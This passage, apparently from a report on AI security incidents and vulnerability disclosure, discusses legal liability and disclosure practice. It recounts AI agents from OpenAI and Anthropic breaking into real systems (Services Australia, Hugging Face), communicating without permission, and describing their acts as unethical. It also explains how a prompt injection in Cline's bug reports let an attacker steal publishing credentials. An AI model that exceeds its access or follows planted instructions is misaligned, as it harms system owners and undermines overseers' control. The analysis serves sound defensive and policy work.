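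A short first notice would have been better, since the agency could have closed the flaw while OpenAI continued to investigate. Belgian law gives a human researcher 24 hours to send such a notice. A company that runs thousands of agents may take longer to discover an intrusion, but once it does, it has no obvious need for more time than a single researcher to report it.

The way OpenAI notified Services Australia caused further delay. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to the agency's inbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day. They read it the next afternoon and spent several days confirming the flaw. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

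That inbox was the right place to report a flaw, but OpenAI also had to report a break-in by its own system. A company in that position should contact the people who handle incidents, say in the first line that an intrusion has taken place, and give the times and addresses that investigators need. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of such incidents within a fixed time. This seems sensible, because a system's owner needs to know about an intrusion just as much when nobody intended it.

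### Where intent lies when an agent acts

The intent to enter McKinsey's system belongs to CodeWall, which operated the agent. The agent proposed the target and chose the queries, but people at CodeWall decided to send it, so CodeWall is responsible for those choices too.

It is harder to say whether CodeWall intended each later step, such as reading the search histories. That may not matter for the basic American offence, where the relevant intent is the intent to enter. It matters more for good faith, because the US Justice Department's charging policy protects research designed to avoid harm. When an agent runs unattended, the operator does most of that designing by setting limits before the run. An operator who sets no limits would struggle to show good faith by arguing that nobody chose the harmful step.

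Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic chose even the first step of the intrusion, so prosecutors might struggle to show that anyone knew the access was unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit who helped develop its policy on researchers, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". On this view, there may have been no criminal intent, even if the intrusion did real damage.

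Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents would make them read like an indictment with a confession. The substitution describes the conduct well, but it also adds a person who can form an intent. American law can often attribute an employee's intent to the employer, but it has no settled rule for doing the same with a model.

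*Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that an independent report by the research nonprofit METR found that some agents had described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". Prosecutors could use such a statement to prove knowledge if an employee had written it. Coming from a model, it is better evidence of what OpenAI could have noticed than of what anyone there knew, because software that monitored the reasoning might have stopped the run.

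The Anthropic incidents are different because the models had been told that their targets were simulated. A person who believed that would not have intended to enter a real company's system. Ignoring signs that the target was real would be closer to recklessness, the word Anthropic used. But the people who set up the test also made a mistake, and they were the ones who could have checked the network connection.

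Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, looks instead at what the developer knew. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it hadn't known its agents might do this. After several incidents, he argues, another would be at least "knowing" on the developer's part.

This argument has some merit, but knowing about a general risk is different from intending a particular intrusion. A taxi company knows that its drivers will have accidents but doesn't intend them. Kajunju's point fits laws on recklessness or negligence better, since these depend on whether someone took an unreasonable risk. It will also be more persuasive against the next developer than against OpenAI in July, because the industry has now had ample warning.

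OpenAI had some warning. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, and on 5 July the company opened a security incident. It then resumed the tests, and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems a few days later. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the agents' improvised message board or understand its significance. A court might have to decide whether the company "knew" something that only one of its teams had seen.

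Uren calls the incidents foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. That is essentially a case for negligence, which doesn't require anyone to have meant harm. It places liability on the developer, who chose to run the test and was able to contain it. Negligence fits intrusions nobody ordered better than a hacking charge does, but the case would be different if the developer had learned of an intrusion and let it continue.

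### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

Hugging Face would be the obvious company to bring a negligence claim. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for the agents' complete records and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had not agreed to either request at the time.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. It argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling had been reported by early December.

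LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law helps LASST answer the objection that the agents did the hacking, not OpenAI. But it doesn't obviously prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because OpenAI could accept responsibility for its agents' actions and still argue that nobody at the company knew about this intrusion while it was happening. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST answers that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before they reached Hugging Face.

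The suit may fail before a judge considers any of this, because LASST brought it under California's Unfair Competition Law and must show that it was injured itself. Bot Mutiny reports that the nonprofit cites as its injury the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the incident. That injury is much less direct than Hugging Face's, and the law on autonomous AI also refers to harm "to the plaintiff".

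LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing systems without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If the court grants it, OpenAI could still argue that it doesn't cover an intrusion the company neither directed nor noticed. An order requiring particular precautions, such as isolating tests from the internet and monitoring the agents, would be easier to enforce because a court could check compliance without deciding what anyone knew.

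Governments are also investigating. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over its safeguards, according to the office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In Australia, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges over the Medicare portal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Anthropic, which faces similar risks, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

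## From the report to the fix and publication

Nobody read OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal until the next afternoon. Outside researchers have the same difficulty, because a careful report protects nobody until the vendor reads it, reproduces the flaw and fixes it. The vendor then has to decide what to pay, whom to tell and what to publish. Most of these steps are harder on AI platforms, because a model's answers vary between runs and an operator can fix a hosted service without outsiders noticing.

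### Finding a channel

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025; revised January 2026) is the most thorough survey of where reports can go. Piao and colleagues took 264 vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, because many companies call themselves AI firms without doing much AI. They searched each vendor's website, the main bounty platforms and a directory of security contacts, and found 168 policies.

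They then looked more closely at the 48 vendors (18%) whose policies mention AI risks, dividing the relevant text into 422 passages and comparing it with archived versions. Two of the researchers independently classified the same 100 passages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most of the 36% of vendors with no public channel for reports were lesser-known companies. Only 8% of model developers had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platform vendors. Someone who finds a flaw in a leading chatbot can therefore nearly always report it to the vendor, but may need to go through a coordinator such as CERT/CC for a flaw in a smaller company's tool.

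Vendors mostly exclude flaws in what a model says, such as jailbreaks and invented facts. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI flaws, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said nobody could reproduce the results consistently. Researchers can help address the reproducibility problem by reporting how many times they tried.

A vendor may act on reports of flaws that it leaves out of its policy. The maker of the coding tool Cursor didn't mention AI flaws in its policy, for example, but has fixed prompt injections in the tool's agent, so the 18% figure probably understates how many vendors would act on a report. The study's data also end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities.

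### Reproducing the flaw

Developers told Longpre and colleagues, who designed the FLARE-AI reporting system, that a flaw report needs to give the model, its version, how the person accessed it and sometimes the country. Claude, for instance, is available through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products, and a flaw may exist in only one of them. Most of the 12 reporting systems in their survey asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

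The evidence for a report can itself be illegal. For example, if an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher may commit an offence by keeping one or attaching it to the report. Only one of the 12 systems included guidance on this. It is safest for the researcher to name the model and describe the problem in general terms in the report, and to take the material to the authorities allowed to receive it.

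In triage, a vendor sorts reports by credibility and urgency. AI has made this harder because plausible reports now take little effort to write, and a maintainer may need hours to refute one that took a minute to generate. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, describes how poor AI-written reports preceded the closure of the project's bug bounty. The *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sensibly requires a security engineer to review each flaw that OpenAI's automated tools find in other companies' software before the company reports it, so the finder does most of the checking.

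An honest report can still be hard to check when the evidence is a model's output. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, told OpenAI that ChatGPT had leaked other users' health and personal information. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a "triage failure" and the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem": a model can invent a convincing medical history, so a reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether it belongs to a real person. OpenAI's programme later reopened the report, accepted it at the highest priority and paid $2,000.

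The vendor can search its stored conversations for the disputed text. An exact match of a long passage is strong evidence of a leak. Finding no match is weaker evidence against one, because the model may have paraphrased the original or the user may have deleted it. The search also requires staff to handle private conversations. Planting a random marker in the researcher's own second account avoids most of these problems, but someone who finds a leak by accident won't have planted one. A reviewer who rejects every such report as a hallucination will therefore miss some real breaches.

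### Repairing a model and paying for the report

Engineers can fix a missing permission check by adding it to the code and testing it. When the flaw is in a model's behaviour, they may add a filter, change the model's standing instructions or retrain it. A filter is quick to install, but it may catch only the wording in the report and miss paraphrases. Retraining can have a broader effect, but takes longer and may change unrelated behaviour. For prompt injection, it is often more reliable to limit what the assistant can do, for example by requiring the user's approval before it sends an email. The model may still follow the planted instruction, but the user can stop the email before it leaks anything.

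Confirming such a repair takes many trials. Suppose a vendor repeats an injection 20 times after the fix and it fails every time. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of 20 straight failures would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 14%. The result therefore doesn't rule out an injection that still works one time in eight. The vendor would need 299 straight failures to be similarly confident that the rate is below 1%. It should also try new wordings, because these figures apply only to the wording it tested.

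A fixed vulnerability can return when the vendor updates the model. The vendor would catch some of these failures by rerunning the researcher's test on each new version. Researchers can ask for this in the report and offer to retest the model themselves, although a vendor that has closed the case may no longer permit retesting.

Vendors don't generally pay less for AI flaws than for other flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty used their ordinary scale, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less. Payment usually comes with conditions on what the researcher may say afterwards.

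### One image library and many vendors

Hacktron reported its findings to OpenAI and Discourse on the same day, and both had fixes within two days. But the flaw that let Hacktron into the forum was in libheif, a library for opening certain image formats, and neither company could fix it for everyone else who used the library. Many products include libheif indirectly. Discourse got it through an image-processing program and the Debian Linux packages underneath its software. Cornelißen points out that a scan of Discourse's own list of dependencies would therefore have missed it.

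According to rootxharsh and colleagues, libheif's maintainers had changed the vulnerable code the previous year but had not documented this as a security fix. This could explain why the change never reached Discourse. Debian keeps the programs in a stable release at nearly the same version for years and copies in individual corrections (backporting). Its volunteers can't copy every change, so they look for those labelled as security fixes.

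There is some doubt about which flaw this was. Cornelißen identifies it as CVE-2026-32882, which became public in May 2026. But Debian's *CVE-2026-32882* describes a flaw that lets an attacker read memory or crash the program, while Hacktron's also allowed writing to memory. The fix that Hacktron relied on was therefore probably public in 2025, without a label, whereas Cornelißen's match implies that it became public in May 2026.

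Hacktron later found that many other products were exploitable through flaws in the same library, though not necessarily the same flaws. The table lists what the makers of some of these products had to do.

| Who had to act | What they did | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| libheif's maintainers | Corrected the library | Advisories and new versions |
| Debian and Ubuntu | Backported corrections to their packages | Dated security notices |
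| Discourse | Rebuilt its software and isolated image processing | Advisory of 28 July |
| Next.js, a web framework | Stopped processing AVIF pictures | Advisory and new versions of 25 August |
| GitHub | Updated the edition that customers run themselves | Release notes and a CVE number |
| Slack and Meta | Had to repair their own servers | No notice from either company on Hacktron's list |

Linux distributions released fixes for the same flaws at different times. On 29 June, Ubuntu's *USN-8479-1* (2026) fixed CVE-2026-47178, which might let an attacker run code. Debian's *DSA-6417-1*, which Cornelißen dates to 8 August, 40 days later, includes the same flaw among its twelve. Debian 13 received a fix for CVE-2026-62289 18 days before some older Ubuntu releases got theirs in Ubuntu's *USN-8683-1* (2026). Debian's *CVE-2026-62292* lists Debian 12 as still vulnerable to a flaw that has been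 fixed in Debian 13. An attacker could read the first notice about a flaw and try it on everyone still waiting for a fix.

Web frameworks had to wait for sharp, the component that connects them to libheif. Docker's *GHSA-rgj7-g3m4-5g8c* reproduces sharp's advisory, which rates the problem "High" because sharp has no networking features of its own. Libheif's maintainers had rated two of the flaws "Critical". Averlon's *GHSA-26w7-cxv4-gfx2* rates the resulting flaw in Astro, a framework that uses sharp, at 9.8 out of 10. Each rating is defensible for its product, but a company that immediately repairs only critical flaws could have put off the sharp update that its website needed.

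Next.js (2026) had announced a security release for 26 August but brought it forward by a day after learning of a second critical flaw. *August 2026 Security Release* (Rahal and Silbermann, 2026) traces that flaw to a dependency, which Vercel (2026), the company behind Next.js, identifies as libheif. Vercel protected the sites it hosts without its customers doing anything, but people who run Next.js themselves had to install the update. Discourse likewise protected the forums it hosts, while people who run their own had to rebuild the whole installation, because updating through the web page might have left the old library in place.

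Discourse published its advisory 11 days before Debian's batch of fixes and four weeks before the Next.js release. It had a good reason, since people running their own forums needed to act. But attackers could also learn from the advisory to look at how other services handle pictures. A coordinator can ask everyone to publish on the same day, although that is difficult with so many parties. The private mailing list that gives Linux distributors early warnings allows at most 14 days of secrecy, and each additional recipient is another possible leak. Labeling the original correction as a security fix would have been easier and could have given Debian a year's start.

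Less information is public about Slack and Meta than about the others. Hacktron links its entry for Slack to a short video and its entry for Meta to libheif's advisory, and it withholds the name of another affected service. Hosted services often don't assign a CVE number because customers have nothing to install, but Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, which it fixed on its own servers. A dated entry like that lets customers check whether they used the service while it was vulnerable.

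### Silence and deadlines

Many bounty programmes, including OpenAI's under its 2024 rules, require researchers to keep their findings confidential until the vendor agrees to publication. A researcher who publishes anyway may lose the reward and the safe harbor.

Vendors have a fair argument for some control over timing. They know whether a fix works and whether other companies are still exposed, and a researcher who has already been paid loses little by waiting. That argument no longer applies after the repair, but the duty of confidentiality may continue. If the flaw stays secret, customers can't consider it when judging the service, and competitors can't check their own products for the same mistake.

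OpenAI gives itself more freedom to publish than it gives researchers who report flaws to it. When it finds a flaw in someone else's software, it normally waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but may go ahead if the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence". Researchers whose reports OpenAI ignores should arguably have the same freedom.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to make 90 days the usual deadline. The policies still differ considerably:

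| Policy | When details may become public |
|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days after the report, or 30 days after the fix if the vendor meets that deadline; 7 days to fix a flaw under active attack |
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report, with exceptions |
| OpenAI, for flaws reported to it (2024 rules) | When OpenAI releases them, with a target of 90 days |
| OpenAI, for flaws it finds elsewhere | No fixed date |
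| Belgian law | When the national cybersecurity centre consents |

AI has increased the pressure to shorten these periods. Anyone can compare a program before and after a security update, and the difference points to the flaw. Specialists used to need days or weeks to turn that information into a working exploit. Hacktron reports that, with a leading model, it went from first probing a new target to running commands on it in one to three days.

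A shorter deadline helps with only part of this problem. Suppose users take 30 days to install an update and attackers need 21 days to build an exploit from it, leaving users exposed for 9 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to 2 days, the exposure rises to 28 days. Reducing the vendor's deadline from 90 days to 45 changes neither figure, because the deadline covers the time before the update comes out. Faster installation would help, as would telling the makers of dependent products sooner. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial intended to alert companies that build on an affected product. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details.

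The case for a shorter deadline is stronger for hosted platforms. The operator can install a repair for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with its sign-in system in about 14 hours, and a criminal with the same tools may find the flaw while the vendor deliberates. A few weeks should usually be enough to fix a missing permission check, and the researcher can publish soon after the repair. CodeWall published its account of McKinsey's platform only nine days after discovering the flaw, but McKinsey had already closed the open entry points. Retraining a model may reasonably take longer, provided the vendor reduces the danger in the meantime, for instance by turning off a connector.

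### Publishing exploit code

Working exploit code lets defenders test their fix and recognise an attack in their logs. It also lets other researchers check a claim, which they can't easily do for CodeWall's test of McKinsey because CodeWall withheld its inputs. However, people who could never have written the exploit can also run it. AI weakens that objection somewhat, since a skilled attacker can now use it to rebuild many exploits from the update. The objection still applies, because even Hacktron needed experienced people to guide the models.

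The security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone could plant a prompt injection in a bug report on the public project page of Cline, an AI coding assistant. An AI agent that sorted those reports would follow the injected instructions, and an attacker could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and sent several reminders without getting a useful reply. He published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable agent within about half an hour.

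On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. People downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline replaced it. Cline had tried to cancel its exposed credentials after Khan's post, but had left one working.

Both sides can cite this case. Publication got Cline to act within half an hour, after 39 days of private messages had failed, and the attack would not have worked if Cline had cancelled the right credential. But Khan had tested his exploit on a public copy of Cline's project, and he later said that someone else had found it there and used it against Cline. If so, his code did help an attacker, but through the test and not necessarily through the article.

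Khan was right to go public, though he could have reduced the risk by testing in a private copy. A short warning without the exploit might have prompted Cline to act just as quickly, but the agent's configuration was public, so even the warning would have given a capable attacker a good start. When a vendor doesn't respond, researchers could first ask a coordinator to contact the vendor, and share the exploit only with the vendor and companies that can block the attack. Once users have had time to update, there is much less reason to withhold the exploit. That time may be very short for a hosted platform, but an injection that no longer works on one assistant may still work on a competitor's.

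### Telling the people whose data was exposed

A vendor that fixes a flaw may also have to explain what happened to the people whose data was exposed. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes any security breach that leads to unauthorised access to personal data. The definition makes no exception for good motives, so a researcher who reads a stranger's conversation without permission has normally caused a breach, even without copying anything.

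The vendor doesn't necessarily have to report a breach caused by a researcher's test. The company responsible for the data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only for high-risk breaches, which would exempt many researchers' tests. Even when no notice is required, the company must keep an internal record of the breach.

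The researcher's conduct affects the level of risk. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, accepts in its guidance that a breach may pose little risk if the data went to a recipient the company can trust to return or delete it. The Board had in mind cases such as a letter sent to the wrong supplier. A stranger who broke in is harder to trust, but the vendor has much better grounds for deciding that the risk is low if that person gives a real name, lists every record opened and has kept nothing.

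American rules vary by state and are often narrower. California's law, for example, covers the unauthorised "acquisition" of specified kinds of information, such as a name together with a social security number or medical details. A lawyer could argue that briefly viewing a record isn't acquiring it. An embarrassing conversation about a marriage might not be covered at all, even though exposing it could hurt the user more than exposing many of the items on the list.

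If a researcher could open users' conversations, others may have done so earlier, so the vendor has to check its logs for their access as well as the researcher's. If the logs don't go back far enough, the vendor can't rule out that someone else got in. It should tell users how long the flaw existed and what access it can't rule out. The conversations also describe people who have never used the service, and the vendor may have no way to reach them.

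A clear report may start the legal deadline for notifying a breach. Under the Board's guidance, a company is aware of a breach once someone shows it clear evidence that they have received a customer's data. A vendor therefore can't wait until triage ends to involve its privacy staff. If the vendor runs the platform for another business, it must tell that business about the breach without undue delay. For instance, the developer of a recruitment chatbot would have to tell the employer whose applicants were affected.

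Vendors can lawfully say nothing about some intrusions. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed its technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the company told its staff and board but not the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data. That is a reasonable basis for not notifying customers, though they might still have wanted to know how well the company protected itself. Neither a bounty payment nor a confidentiality agreement with the finder cancels a duty to notify the people whose data was taken. Uber's former security chief was convicted partly because he disguised a data theft as bounty research.

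### Flaws that several models share

Some prompts that get past one company's safeguards also work on its competitors' models. The finder then has the same problem as with libheif, except that there is no shared library to fix. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, so researchers have to notify each company separately. The 12 reporting systems in the study had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three accepted anonymous reports.

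FLARE-AI is their attempt to replace this with a single form. The reporter first states whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could use the flaw maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which later questions appear. Six fields are compulsory and up to 30 are available. The reporter can then download a file that other organisations' software can read, or have it sent to a selection of developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which reduces the damage if someone breaks into the system.

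So far, the team has evaluated the form more than its effects. Between June and August 2025, it consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team corrected both. The team has not yet measured whether people report more flaws with FLARE-AI, or whether vendors sort and fix them faster. Several recipients have committed to connecting their systems to receive reports automatically, but this does not guarantee that they will act on them.

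Sending one report to many companies also makes timing harder. The reporter gives a planned publication date on the form, but the recipients don't have to agree to it. A vendor that announces its fix early may expose the others, but if they all wait for the slowest, users of every model stay at risk. FLARE-AI would be more useful with a default deadline and a coordinator who could adjust it.

Coordinated flaw disclosure, which Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed in 2024, addresses disputes over whether something is a flaw. Vendors would publish what a model is for and how it should behave, researchers would submit statistical evidence that it behaves otherwise, and an independent panel would settle disagreements. Organisers tried this at the DEF CON hacking conference that year on a single open model, OLMo, whose developer had agreed to take part. Longpre and colleagues regard the trial as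 proof that the process can work at scale, but nobody has yet tried it on a flaw shared by competing companies, one of which denies that it is a flaw.
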